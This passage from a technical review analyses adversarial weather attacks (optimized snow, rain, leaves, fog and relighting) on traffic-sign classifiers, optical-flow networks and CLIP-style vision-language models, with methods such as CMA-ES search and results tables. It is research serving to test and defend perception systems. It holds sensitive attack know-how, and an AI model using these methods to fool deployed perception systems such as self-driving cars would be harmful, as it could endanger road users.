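The results fit this distinction fairly well. Yield, with its unique outline, was the only sign to resist any of the snowballs. The network was least confident about yield before the attack, so higher initial confidence doesn't explain the resistance. *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (Etim, 2024) reports similar results from an earlier experiment with the same network and the same five types of sign. That experiment searched over the position, angle and size of a leaf, up to half the area of the sign. All three kinds of leaf fooled the network on the merge, pedestrian crossing and turn right signs, one of the three worked on the stop sign, and none worked on yield.

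With all three leaves and all nine snowballs, the network labelled the merge sign "pedestrian crossing" with 96 to 97% confidence. Leaves and snowballs look very different, so the error probably depends on which parts of the sign stay visible rather than on the texture of what covers it.

The high confidence is a fault even if the symbol is gone. Suppose, for illustration, that pedestrian crossings make up 40% of the diamond signs in the training data and merge signs 10%. An ideal observer looking at a blank diamond would also answer "pedestrian crossing", but with only 40% confidence. A car could respond sensibly to that, for example by slowing down until it has a better view, but it can't if the classifier reports 97%.

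For the stop sign, the label "speed limit 25" looks more like a real weakness, if the snowball left enough of the octagon visible. Etim didn't report what share of the sign the snowballs covered or ask people to name the attacked signs. People may also rely on lettering more than the official shapes suggest. In a user study in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), 68% of participants recognized an artificial image containing the word "STOP" as a stop sign, compared with 21% for images from the paper's own attack. However, the study didn't test whether people recognize a real octagon with its text covered.

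*The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) notes that effective attacks on signs typically cover the numbers, text or pictures. It places patches along the rim instead, with success rates of up to 90%. A driver can still read such a sign, so these errors are much better evidence of a flaw in the classifier than errors caused by a snowball in the middle of a merge sign.

The raindrops are somewhere in between. The search targets the regions that the classifier relies on, which are often the regions that a person would need too. With 20 drops, VGG-19 still recognized 82% of parrots but only 22% of Walker hounds. ImageNet has 120 breeds of dog, and telling them apart depends on the fine detail that blur removes. People might also fail to name the breed in many of these pictures, although they would surely still see a dog. Counting any dog breed as correct would separate mistakes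 about the breed from failures to recognize a dog.

The one-pixel snow leaves gaps everywhere, so it can't hide a whole object. Kassaw and colleagues found that deep networks, especially convolutional ones, have much more trouble than people recognizing objects seen through gaps in fences or leaves. That makes a weakness in the classifier the more likely explanation for the snow mask's effect, but their images were larger than the 32-pixel-wide ones in the snow attack, where a few opaque pixels can cover a whole ear or wheel.

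All three attacks would benefit from a control used in occlusion research, which is to change the colour of the occluding shapes while keeping them in the same places. King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) did this with stripes drawn over objects in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*. Their 165 participants saw a striped picture and then a clear one, for 150 milliseconds each, and judged whether both showed the same kind of object. They were right 93.0% of the time without stripes, 87.4% with black stripes and 85.5% with stripes in a colour from the background. Older convolutional networks, by contrast, did worst with black stripes. Since the stripes hide the same pixels whatever their colour, the differences must come from how people and networks respond to the stripes themselves.

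The equivalent for snowballs would be to paste a plain grey disc of the same shape in the same spot. If the classifier then labels the sign correctly, the snowball's appearance caused the error. If it doesn't, the snowball probably caused the error by hiding part of the sign, and the next step is to ask people whether they can still name the sign.

### Combining sampled positions with gradients

An attacker who has the model's gradients doesn't have to choose between using them for everything and not using them at all. Venkatesh, Wong and Kolter (2023), in *Adversarial robustness in discontinuous spaces via alternating sampling & descent*, treat the two kinds of parameter differently. Their simplest example is a small square patch that the attacker pastes onto an image. Its colours can change smoothly, so they have useful gradients, but its location jumps from one whole pixel to the next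 and has none. One round of the search goes like this:

1. Draw several locations from a bell-shaped distribution.
2. Fix the patch at the first location and improve its colours by projected gradient descent.
3. Move the finished patch to each of the other locations and record the loss.
4. Shift and reshape the distribution toward the locations with the highest losses.

Step 3 saves a lot of computation, because the attacker optimizes the colours only once per round. With 10 gradient steps and 7 locations, a round takes 10 + 7 − 1 = 16 runs of the model, and three rounds take 48. However, colours tuned for one location may not be the best for another.

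On CIFAR-10, with a patch of 4 by 4 pixels and a budget of 50 runs, Venkatesh and colleagues measured these accuracies for an undefended network:

| How the attacker chooses location and colours | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Evolutionary search for both | 52% |
| Random locations, gradients for colours | 28% |
| Evolutionary search for location, gradients for colours | 22% |

Using gradients to choose the colours matters much more than searching cleverly for the location, partly because a location is only two numbers, so a few random tries cover the options reasonably well.

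The same paper shows that a small search budget can make a classifier look much more robust than it is. On rendered 3D traffic signs with seven adjustable camera and light settings, the combined method reduced accuracy to 46% after 225 runs, while a grid search followed by gradient steps reduced it to 27% after about 15,000 runs. The raindrop results may understate the attack's strength in the same way, since the length of that search is unknown.

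For snow, the obvious approach is to sample the flakes' positions and use gradients for their brightness. Evolutionary search could handle the 40 coordinates of twenty raindrops, but 1,000 flakes have 2,000 coordinates, which form far too many pairs for it to handle. It would be more practical to scatter the flakes at random several times, optimize their brightness each time and keep the worst result for the classifier. The method in the middle row of the table does this, and it came within six points of the best method.

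## Searching for rain that misleads vision-language models

Evolutionary search can't handle the coordinates of 1,000 separate flakes, but it becomes practical when a few numbers describe all the rain. Hu and colleagues used it this way in January 2026 in a two-stage rainy-day attack on vision-language models, which connect pictures with text. Their attack tunes the lighting and the general look of the rain without searching over the positions of the streaks, whereas the gradient-based rain attack on ordinary classifiers adjusts every streak.

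### How a CLIP-style model classifies a picture

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks trained together on pictures and their captions. An image encoder f_v turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder f_t does the same for text. Training makes the two lists similar when the picture and the text belong together.

To classify a photograph I, the user writes a short text T_k for each label, such as "a photo of a bus", and picks the label with the highest similarity:

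S_k(I) = ⟨f_v(I), f_t(T_k)⟩.

This is called zero-shot classification because the user can supply new labels without retraining the model. Many models that write captions or answer questions about pictures use an image encoder from CLIP or a similar model, so an attack on the encoder may also affect these models.

The attacker needs a wrong label to score higher than the true one. Suppose a photograph of a train scores 0.27 for "train" and 0.25 for "bus". Rain that lowers the "train" score to 0.24 without changing the "bus" score is enough to change the answer.

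### Stage one: how strongly to mix in the rain

The first stage blends one fixed rain layer R into the photograph I, as (1 − w)I + wR, and optimizes only the mixing weight w within the range 0.02 to 0.7.

The objective adds up three terms, and the attacker makes the total as small as possible:

- the true label's lead over the best wrong label
- a perceptual penalty, which compares the original and the rainy picture using the internal features of VGG, an older image classifier
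- a penalty on moving w away from a preset value w₀.

This stage moves the picture closer to one of the model's existing semantic boundaries. Hu and colleagues describe this as weakening the boundaries, but the model doesn't change.

Stage one rarely causes an error by itself. When Hu and colleagues tested different penalties on one model, Meta-CLIP, stage one succeeded on at most 38 of 300 images (12.7%), and the model gets about six of those wrong without any rain. Stage two raised the success rate by up to 45 percentage points. The best settings combined a weak perceptual penalty with a strong penalty on moving w. A strong penalty keeps w close to w₀, so the choice of w₀ may matter more here than the optimization.

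### Stage two: the rain's appearance and the lighting

Once w is set, the second stage tunes six properties of the rain: intensity, density, streak length, streak width, direction and blur. The program draws the rain at several scales and adds the layers together to imitate drops at different distances.

It then multiplies the picture by a lighting map

G = 0.5L + 0.5, with L = Σ_i a_i exp(−d_i² / 2r_i²).

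Each term of L is a soft round light with brightness a_i and radius r_i, and d_i is the distance from its centre. The search can change the position, brightness and radius of every light. L is 0 where no light reaches, and pixels there lose half their brightness. For example, a pixel of 0.6 between two streaks falls to 0.36 when the program blends in a black background with w = 0.4, and then to 0.18 if the area is unlit. Two penalties discourage extremes, one on the average of G and one on its brightest spot, but the picture can still change a lot.

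The attack term in stage two is

max(0, δ − (best wrong score − true score)).

It reaches zero once a wrong label leads by the margin δ. After that, making the error worse brings no further gain, so the search can instead make the picture look more like the original.

### One round of CMA-ES

Stage two uses CMA-ES because the rain generator doesn't provide usable gradients. Each candidate is one complete setting of the rain and the lights. In each round, the search draws a batch of candidates, renders and scores them, and shifts and reshapes its sampling distribution to favour settings like the best ones. Hu and colleagues save time by computing the VGG penalty only for the most promising candidates.

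The new centre of the distribution is a weighted average of the best candidates. CMA-ES also adjusts its step size, widening the distribution if the centre has kept moving the same way in recent rounds and narrowing it if the moves have cancelled out.

Here is an invented example with only two parameters. The centre starts at a slant of 0° and a streak length of 20 pixels. The best three candidates have slants of 10°, 14° and 6° and lengths of 26, 30 and 22 pixels. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the new centre has a slant of 10.4° and a length of 26.4 pixels. All three candidates were more slanted and longer than the old centre, so the next batch will tend to pair larger slants with longer streaks.

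*When Lighting Deceives* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attack on the same models that uses CMA-ES to place three virtual light sources, after which an image-generating model relights the photograph to match. With 20 candidates in each of 200 rounds, the search renders up to 4,000 versions of each photograph. The paper's supplement reports about 40 GPU minutes per image. Drawing rain on a photograph should take much less computation than relighting it. For the rain attack, success rose as the batch grew from 5 to 15 candidates and then levelled off.

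### Accuracy with and without the attack

Hu and colleagues used the same 300 photographs as Liu and colleagues. The photographs come from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and show 30 kinds of object, such as buses, zebras and pizzas. The table gives accuracy in percent for four CLIP-style models.

| Attack | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP | OpenAI CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 98 | 98 | 93 |
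| Natural light | 94 | 97 | 97 | 93 |
| Shadow | 84 | 82 | 95 | 79 |
| Optimized relighting (Liu and colleagues) | 46 | 64 | 84 | 51 |
| Two-stage rain | 35 | 42 | 58 | 54 |

The natural-light and shadow attacks are weak baselines because their designers mainly targeted traffic-sign classifiers. Optimized relighting is the strongest baseline. With 300 images, the standard error is at most 2.9 points, so the rain attack is clearly stronger than relighting on the first three models and about equal to it on OpenAI CLIP.

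Hu and colleagues report the same clean and baseline figures as Liu and colleagues, so they evidently reused them. The two experiments may differ in which categories the model could choose from. Liu and colleagues let it choose among all 80 COCO categories, while Hu and colleagues mention both the 80 categories and the 30 selected ones. If Hu and colleagues used the shorter list, their attack had fewer wrong labels to aim for, which made the task harder.

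### Captions and answers

Hu and colleagues then showed the same rainy pictures to six models that generate text, without optimizing the rain again. A language model scored each caption against reference captions, with higher scores being better.

| Model | Clean | Natural light | Shadow | Relighting | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 74.6 | 63.7 | 56.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 72.1 | 71.7 | 71.2 | 61.6 | 46.6 |
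| OpenFlamingo | 70.2 | 69.5 | 67.8 | 53.9 | 46.1 |
| BLIP-2 ViT-L | 75.1 | 70.8 | 68.6 | 60.9 | 51.8 |
| BLIP-2 FlanT5-XL | 75.0 | 71.3 | 68.8 | 62.0 | 45.3 |
| InstructBLIP | 76.5 | 72.1 | 69.8 | 63.2 | 42.9 |

The scores fall by 22 to 34 points. The judge awards up to ten points each for semantic accuracy, a confident tone and overall consistency, so the scores aren't percentages of correct captions. A caption that correctly reports "maybe a bus" in heavy rain loses points for the "maybe", although some doubt is reasonable there.

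The judge may also have changed between columns. Liu and colleagues scored captions with GPT-4, while Hu and colleagues name GPT-4o as their judge. The clean and baseline scores match the earlier ones to the second decimal, so they presumably come from GPT-4. If GPT-4o gives lower scores, part of the apparent drop comes from the change of judge rather than the rain. Scoring the clean captions again with the judge used for the rain captions would be an easy fix.

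Scoring is simpler for visual question answering because the judge only marks each answer right or wrong, though the doubt about the judge applies here too. Scores fell from 45 to 68% on clean images to 14 to 38% with the rain added, and every model lost 27 to 33 points. OpenFlamingo scored lowest, at 14%.

These results show transfer to new tasks more than to new vision networks. Four of the six models use OpenAI CLIP's image encoder and the other two use EVA-CLIP's. Both encoders were among the attack's original targets.

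### How much of the drop comes from the rain?

Hu and colleagues removed the rain and the lighting in turn. The table shows drops in accuracy in percentage points, and its last row is calculated from the other rows.

| Version of the attack | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP | OpenAI CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and lighting | 62 | 56 | 40 | 39 |
| Without lighting | 36 | 45 | 31 | 27 |
| Without multi-scale raindrops | 12 | 17 | 13 | 20 |
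| Rain's share of the full drop | 58–81% | 70–80% | 68–78% | 49–69% |

There are two ways to calculate the rain's share of the drop, and they give different answers because the effects of rain and lighting aren't additive. For OpenCLIP, rain without lighting causes a drop of 36 points, which is 58% of the full drop. Removing the raindrops from the full attack makes the drop 50 points smaller, which is 81%. By either calculation, rain accounts for at least about half of the drop on every model, and usually more.

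The share could be even higher, because "without multi-scale raindrops" might mean that the program still drew rain at a single scale. The third row would then overstate the effect of lighting alone.

In Hu and colleagues' results, removing lighting weakens the rain attack by 26 points on OpenCLIP, the smallest of the four models, and by only 9 on EVA-CLIP, the largest. This is evidence against their conclusion that lighting mainly matters for the larger models. Lighting also explains part of the rain attack's lead over optimized relighting. Without it, the rain attack still beats relighting on Meta-CLIP and EVA-CLIP but loses by 15 points on each of the other two.

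"Rain" here includes both the streaks and the dimming from the blend. The stage-one results suggest that dimming isn't the main cause of the errors, at least for Meta-CLIP, which made few errors with a fixed rain layer at an optimized weight. However, that test used only one rain pattern, and the perceptual penalty may have kept the weight low.

### Would random rain have worked as well?

The ablation doesn't separate the optimization from the rain itself, and Hu and colleagues report no test with random rain. Two attacks on the same four models do have a random version. One is the relighting attack. The other, by Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Surfaces Lie*, warps and shades a picture as if someone had printed it on wrinkled cloth. The drops in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

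| Attack | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP | OpenAI CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting, random | 26 | 17 | 5 | 26 |
| Lighting, optimized | 51 | 34 | 14 | 42 |
| Wrinkles, random | 45 | 30 | 23 | 40 |
| Wrinkles, optimized | 54 | 40 | 32 | 51 |
| Rain, optimized | 62 | 56 | 40 | 39 |

Random lighting causes 36 to 62% of the drop that optimized lighting does, and random wrinkles cause 72 to 83%. If rain falls between these extremes, random rain would account for roughly 22 to 52 points of the 62-point drop on OpenCLIP. Optimization could therefore be responsible for most of the effect or for very little of it.

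I suspect random rain accounts for a large share of the attack's success. Four of the six rain parameters (intensity, density, length and width) make the rain heavier as they increase, so the search may mostly be finding heavier rain, which is harder to see through. It can't place a streak over a particular feature, as an attack that optimizes individual particles can. The penalties should limit how heavy the rain gets, but Hu and colleagues found that success barely changed over a wide range of stage-two penalty weights, which suggests that the penalties don't restrict the rain much.

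Publishing the parameter values that the search chose would be a useful check. If the values cluster at the heavy end of the permitted range, the attack is close to an ordinary test in a downpour. If many successful pictures have light rain with an unusual slant or blur, the search has found a more interesting weakness.

It's also unclear how recognizable the objects remain, because Hu and colleagues report neither a human test nor a naturalness rating for the rainy pictures. Liu and colleagues did ask GPT-4o to rate the naturalness of their pictures on a four-point scale. Clean photographs scored 3.65, while those with optimized relighting scored only 2.11 to 2.17, even though the objective included a perceptual penalty.

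### Related attacks from 2026

The two-stage attack still appears to be the only optimized rain or snow attack on vision-language models. The closest weather attack, *From Clouds to Hallucinations* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses clouds and haze against systems that match an aerial or satellite image to written records and then answer questions using the best matches. It optimizes the clouds so that records about weather displace those that describe the scene.

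Their experiment has the controls that the rain experiment lacks. For a retriever called GeoRSCLIP, a weather-related record appeared among the top five for 0.7% of the 700 clean images. Random cloud-like noise raised this to 5.6%, unoptimized clouds from the attack's own generator to 16.4%, and optimized clouds to 43.3%. Random noise was enough to change the top five for 93.3% of images, but steering the results toward weather-related records took optimization. The benefit of optimization varied a lot between models. On another retriever, RemoteCLIP, it raised the rate only from 6.4% to 8.6%.

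The rain attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, which is easier to achieve than a specific wrong label. Requiring the model to label every picture as, say, an umbrella would better test what CMA-ES adds to random rain.

Thin bright or dark marks can greatly reduce accuracy without any change in lighting. *XSPA* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2026) used gradients to alter only the pixels on two crossed lines, about 1.8% of the image. Accuracy on the same set of photographs fell to 30% for OpenCLIP and 41% for OpenAI CLIP, both lower than under rain, and to about 60% for the other two models. The attacker could give the pixels along the lines different colours, which natural rain wouldn't allow, so this shows what sparse marks can do more than what rain does.

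All six text-generating models in the rain experiment date from 2023 or early 2024, so current models may react differently. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests 11 models from the newer Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families on 42 kinds of image damage at three severities and on seven other transformations, none of which is optimized against the model. Running the two-stage attack on these 11 models, with random rain from the same generator as a control, would show whether newer models resist the attack and how much the search contributes.

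## How sparse particles differ from fog and pixel noise

Suppose an attacker brightens 250 pixels of a grey image by 0.8 each. The image is 224 by 224 pixels, so the L2 size of the change is 0.8 × √250, or about 12.6. If the attacker spreads the same L2 size evenly over all 50,176 pixels, each one changes by 12.6/224, which is about 0.056 or 14/255. The other norms then look like this:

| Norm | 250 bright pixels | Even change | Which is larger |
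|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 250 | 50,176 | even change, 201 times |
| L1 | 200 | 2,833 | even change, 14 times |
| L2 | 12.6 | 12.6 | equal |
| L∞ | 0.8 | 0.056 | bright pixels, 14 times |

Noise "of the same size" as these bright pixels could therefore mean a change of 1/255 per pixel (equal L1), 14/255 (equal L2) or 204/255 (equal L∞). Nobody would notice the noise at 1/255, and at 204/255 it would hide almost all of the picture. The choice of norm can therefore change the result of a comparison between snow and noise.

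None of the norms measures the harm to a classifier. To a first approximation, each pixel raises the loss by its change times its gradient. Suppose the attacker changes each pixel in the direction that raises the loss. If every pixel has a gradient of size g, the even change raises the loss by 2,833g and the bright pixels raise it by only 200g. If only the 250 chosen pixels have a gradient of size g and the rest have a gradient of zero, the bright pixels still raise the loss by 200g, but the even change raises it by only 14g.

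L0 also doesn't measure where the changed pixels are. A vision transformer typically cuts an image of this size into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A compact square of about 250 pixels touches at most four patches. The same number of pixels scattered at random touches about 72% of the patches on average, so snow can change few pixels and still reach most patches.

### Training on noise helps against snow made for the same network

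If particles had nothing in common with pixel noise, training on noise shouldn't help against them. Kaufmann and colleagues found in 2023 that it does help against optimized snow. All figures are accuracies in percent:

| Network | Trained on | Clean | Noise, 4/255 | Snow | Gabor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | clean images | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| ResNet-50 | L∞ noise, 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 15.6 | 1.2 |
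| ResNet-50 | L2 noise, size 5 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| ConvNeXt-base | L∞ noise, 4/255 | 76.1 | 58.0 | 30.2 | 12.8 |
| ViT-base | L∞ noise, 4/255 | 76.8 | 57.1 | 27.1 | 19.5 |

Training on noise only partially protects against snow. The four noise-trained networks keep 61 to 76% of their clean accuracy under noise, but only 27 to 40% under snow. For ResNet-50, noise training also lowers clean accuracy by 20 to 22 points, more than it raises accuracy under snow.

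Still, it's surprising that noise training helps at all, because the training images contained nothing like snow. The L∞ limit excludes visible flakes, and under an L2 limit of 5, an attacker can brighten only 13 pixels of a colour image by 0.8 in all three channels. A plausible reason is that noise training makes the loss less steep, so each gradient step achieves less, whatever the attacker is drawing.

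The Gabor column shows that training on one diffuse pattern gives little protection against another, so the results don't fit a simple rule that noise training protects against diffuse changes but not sparse ones. Like the snow attack, the Gabor attack optimizes the entries of a sparse grid and applies a filter to each, but it produces a stripy pattern over much of the picture. Noise training barely helps ResNet-50 against this pattern, and two networks without adversarial training, ConvNeXt-V2-large (23.1%) and Swin-base (32.0%), do better against it than the noise-trained ConvNeXt and ViT. The columns don't show which attack is harder in general, because the attack sizes are set separately, with an L2 limit on the snow variables and an L∞ limit on the Gabor variables.

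Fog is similar. In the 2020 version of the benchmark, L2 training helped against snow but not against fog. In the 2019 version, Kang and colleagues could not get a high robustness score against fog except by training on fog directly. (The attack builds a cloudy texture by repeatedly filling in points between existing ones, and optimizes the values it fills in.)

A ResNet-50 trained on fog reached 64.7% accuracy at the largest fog size in the 2019 tests. The corresponding figures were 41.2% for snow and 12.9% for L∞ noise of 32/255. Most of the foggy images therefore still contain the information needed to recognize the object, but training on noise doesn't teach the network to use it. The 2023 benchmark includes fog only among its extra attacks, so its main results don't show whether this holds for newer networks.

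### It may not help against particles made for another network

Zhai and colleagues report a seemingly opposite result for rain. They optimized rain and pixel noise against a plain Inception v3, then tested both on a version whose training included noise made for several other networks (ensemble adversarial training). The noise fooled this defended network on 15.9% of images and the rain on 65.7%.

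Zhai and colleagues did not match the rain and noise attacks in size. If the noise had the usual limit for this method, 16/255, its L2 size on a 299 by 299 pixel image would be about 19 per colour channel. The rain had about 447 seeds. With 15 copies of each, no overlaps and a brightness of at most 0.3, its L2 size would be at most about 25. By this rough estimate, the attacks are similar in L2, but the rain is about five times larger in L∞ and the noise is about three times larger in L1. Whether they were equally strong therefore has no clear answer, because it depends on the norm used.

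It is more useful to compare the same attack on a network with and without the defence, because the size of the attack then stays constant. Zhai and colleagues tested both versions of Inception-ResNet v2, again with images made for plain Inception v3. These are attack success rates:

| Change to the image | Without the defence | With ensemble training |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | 46.4% | 7.0% |
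| Optimized rain | 50.1% | 59.2% |
| Ordinary rain, same streak area | 41.6% | not tested |

Training that nearly eliminated errors from noise did not protect against rain, and the rain attack's success rate rose by nine percentage points. Some of the rise may come from the defended network being less accurate on clean images, but its error on those images is presumably no higher than its 7.0% error under noise.

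A possible explanation is in the last row, where ordinary rain fools each of the three undefended networks that the attacker didn't optimize against 42 to 44% of the time. Optimizing the rain for Inception v3 adds only 9 to 19 points. If ordinary rain affects the defended networks about as much, most of the 65.7% comes from a general difficulty with rain. Training a network to ignore faint noise doesn't expose it to bright streaks.

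The transfer experiment by Kaufmann and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Noise made for ResNet-50 lowered the accuracy of their noise-trained Swin-small by half a point, compared with 5.4 points for ViT-small and 7.3 for ConvNeXt-V2-tiny, neither of which had adversarial training. Under snow made for ResNet-50, Swin-small kept 68% of its clean accuracy, ViT-small 71% and ConvNeXt-V2-tiny 79%. So the noise training protected Swin-small from transferred noise but gave it no visible advantage against transferred snow.

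These results suggest that noise training helps when the attacker optimizes particles against the network itself, but not when the particles come from elsewhere. This conclusion is tentative because Swin-small did almost as badly as the undefended networks under snow optimized directly against it. A cleaner test would evaluate both the ordinary and the noise-trained ResNet-50 on snow optimized against a third network.

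### Noise and snow rank optical-flow networks differently

For optical flow, Schmalfuss and colleagues compared snow with two pixel-noise attacks on the same six networks. The figures are the average change in the estimated motion, in pixels:

| Attack | FlowNet2 | FlowNetCR | SpyNet | RAFT | GMA | FlowFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 noise | 11.77 | 13.82 | 7.83 | 12.96 | 12.83 | 14.68 |
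| L∞ noise | 7.58 | 13.69 | 5.07 | 11.07 | 11.40 | 12.35 |
| Optimized snow | 16.83 | 16.28 | 9.94 | 10.32 | 9.85 | 7.10 |

FlowFormer is the least robust network under L2 noise and the most robust under snow. FlowNet2 is the second most robust under both kinds of noise and the least robust under snow. Both networks fit Schmalfuss and colleagues' conclusion that networks that resist noise well tend to resist snow poorly.

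The other four networks fit this less well. SpyNet resists noise best but ranks in the middle under snow, about level with GMA. FlowNetCRobust is among the most affected by everything. The rank correlation between the snow row and the noise rows is about −0.3 for L2 and −0.2 for L∞, and with six networks it would have to be around −0.9 to rule out chance. The figures support the weaker claim that resistance to noise is a poor guide to resistance to snow.

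Fog is probably more harmful than the attack results in the same paper suggest. Optimized fog changed the estimates by only 0.7 to 3.4 pixels, compared with 7.2 to 21.4 for optimized snow on the same frames. But random fog did more damage than optimized fog, changing the estimates by 3.2 to 5.9 pixels on the full training set. On KITTI, a dataset of real road scenes, random fog did about as much damage as random snow. The low figures for optimized fog therefore seem to reflect the attack's setup, which for instance kept the fog static in the scene, more than any general weakness of diffuse weather. Fog and particles do seem to need different training, since training RAFT on random snow made it more robust to rain but not to fog.

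### Scores for fog, snow and Gabor noise go together

The 2019 version of the benchmark provides the strongest evidence against a clean divide between sparse and diffuse changes. Kang and colleagues trained networks on different attacks, scored each network against every attack by UAR, and correlated the scores for each pair of attacks. Scores for different kinds of pixel noise were highly correlated with each other. So were scores for fog, snow and Gabor noise, even though snow is sparse and the other two cover much of the picture. Scores for fog correlated little with those for pixel noise.

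Snow and fog scores can be correlated across networks even if noise training helps against snow and not fog, because a correlation compares the order of the scores, not their level. For example, if three networks score 20, 40 and 60 on snow and 4, 5 and 6 on fog, the two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, although none of the networks resists fog.

Each correlation is calculated from only seven defences, because Kang and colleagues left out networks trained on either attack in the pair. With seven points, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level. The seven defences also aren't independent. For fog and snow, most of the remaining networks had trained on some form of pixel noise or JPEG noise.

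If the pattern is real, it may make sense to group attacks by how much control the attacker has. Pixel noise lets the attacker change each pixel independently, while fog, snow and Gabor noise use a drawing procedure that changes many pixels together. This difference could matter more than how many pixels change.

### Hiding the same area with specks or with blocks

Occlusion studies can separate the effect of arrangement from the effect of amount by hiding the same number of pixels in different patterns. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) covered between 0 and 100% of each picture with mid-grey shapes. "Snow" consisted of dots one to three pixels wide, and "rain" of thin, nearly vertical streaks. They compared these with six vertical bars and with a single block that grows from the left edge. They drew everything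 at random, with no optimization.

The score is the average accuracy over all levels of coverage, as a percentage of the accuracy on clear pictures:

| CLIP-style model | Snow | Rain | Bars | Single block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50x4 | 38.2 | 32.6 | 50.0 | 72.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | 50.2 | 45.9 | 60.6 | 75.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 60.0 | 54.7 | 54.5 | 74.8 |
| PE-Core ViT-L/14 | 60.4 | 62.2 | 81.1 | 78.8 |

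Specks and streaks reduce every model's accuracy more than a single block of the same total area does. With about 80% of the picture covered, bars lowered PE-Core's accuracy by 21.6 points and rain lowered it by 60.2. On ViT-B/16, however, bars do at least as much damage as snow or rain.

ResNet-50x4 and ViT-B/16 are comparable because they have about the same number of parameters and both label 34.8% of the clear pictures correctly. They are nearly equal under the single block, but ViT-B/16 leads by 22 points under snow and rain. The test set has only about 30 pictures for each of 18 vehicle types, so gaps of a few points mean little, but the 22-point gap is too large to dismiss.

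The score can mislead about robustness when clean accuracy differs. Retraining only the final layer of another CLIP-style model raised its average accuracy in snow slightly, from 30% to 32%, but lowered its snow score from 54.0 to 36.0 because its clean accuracy rose much more, from 55.6% to 88.0%. Average accuracy in snow is the snow score multiplied by clean accuracy.

Most tests of vision transformers hide whole patches instead of specks. *TdAttenMix* (2025) describes the standard test, introduced in 2021, which removes random patches, patches on the object or patches in the background. Results vary widely even between models with similar accuracy on clear images. In *Growing to See* (2026), two transformers whose clean accuracies differed by less than a percentage point kept about 75% and 52% of that accuracy when half the patches were missing. *CODI* (2026) also hides the patches that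 receive the most attention, which is closer to what an attacker would do.

Tests that hide half the patches don't carry over directly to snow. They leave the other half clear, whereas 250 scattered pixels leave only about 28% of the patches untouched. The scattered pixels change each affected patch far less, though.

*CertMask* (2025), a defence against patch attacks, guarantees correct answers on 75.5% of images with a vision transformer, as long as the attacker stays inside one patch covering 2% of the picture. It uses a set of masks, at least one of which covers the whole patch. No small mask can cover snowflakes spread over the entire picture, so the guarantee doesn't extend to them, even if the flakes cover much less than 2% of it.

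### Attacks that change only a few pixels

An L0 attacker can choose a fixed number of pixels and set each to any colour, while a snow attack with fixed flakes can't choose which pixels to change. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports results for 50 pixels on ImageNet, or 0.1% of the picture. An XCiT, the only robust transformer among its ImageNet models, classified 40.3% of images correctly after a random search and 30.5% after a gradient-based attack. Both attacks had thousands of steps to choose pixels and colours, so snow at random positions should do much less damage for the same number of pixels.

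Gradients are less reliable for these attacks than for faint noise. For a pixel change v, the gradient predicts a loss change of g·v, with a possible error that grows with v². Raising v from 0.056 to 0.8 multiplies the predicted effect by 14 and the possible error by 201. The paper tested these predictions on two robust ImageNet networks, using the 0.1% of pixels with the largest predicted harm. The gradient predicted that changing one of these pixels would reduce the true label's lead by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but the lead grew by 0.02 to 0.05.

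Snow attacks partly avoid this problem because they change the brightness in many small steps and recompute the gradient each time. A flake also averages the gradient over several pixels, which may smooth out some of the errors.

Training against few-pixel attacks is harder than training against noise. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) points out that L1, L2 and L∞ limits define convex sets, so the halfway point between two permitted changes is also permitted. An L0 limit isn't convex, because the halfway point between changes to two separate sets of 250 pixels changes 500 pixels, which breaks a 250-pixel limit. Finding strong L0 attacks therefore takes more steps, and training has to repeat them for every batch. Snow with fixed flake positions is easier in this respect, because an L2 limit on the brightness values is convex.

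A network trained on one sparse attack can also look more robust than it is. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested two CIFAR-10 networks trained against a gradient-based sparse attack. They correctly classified 75 to 84% of images under that kind of attack, but only 35 to 61% under random search. On these networks, the gradient's predictions of how changing single pixels would affect the loss were negatively correlated with the true effects, which misled the attack. Anyone who trains a network on gradient-optimized snow should also test it with a gradient-free attack.

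### Frequency content or missing evidence?

One common explanation for why particles and noise affect networks differently is frequency content, meaning how quickly brightness changes from one place to the next. Fog varies slowly across the picture, pixel noise can vary from each pixel to its neighbour, and a thin streak varies quickly across its width but slowly along its length. A network that has learned to ignore rapid variation would then cope with noise and partly with fine snow, but not with fog.

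This fits the results for ResNet-50 under optimized snow and for fog, but it doesn't easily explain why noise training failed against thin rain streaks made for another network. Zhai and colleagues mention that some rain-removal methods treat streaks as high-frequency noise, but they use this idea to motivate their rain generator and don't test it. A direct test would vary the width of the flakes while keeping their number and total brightness constant, and check whether noise training helps less as the flakes get wider.

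The other explanation is that particles hide local evidence, such as an eye or the edge of a wheel. The amount hidden can't fully explain the damage, because van Woerden and colleagues hid equal areas and still found large differences. Specks may do more damage because they interrupt details everywhere, or because they add hundreds of false edges. Those experiments can't separate the two effects, since every grey dot both interrupts details and adds edges.

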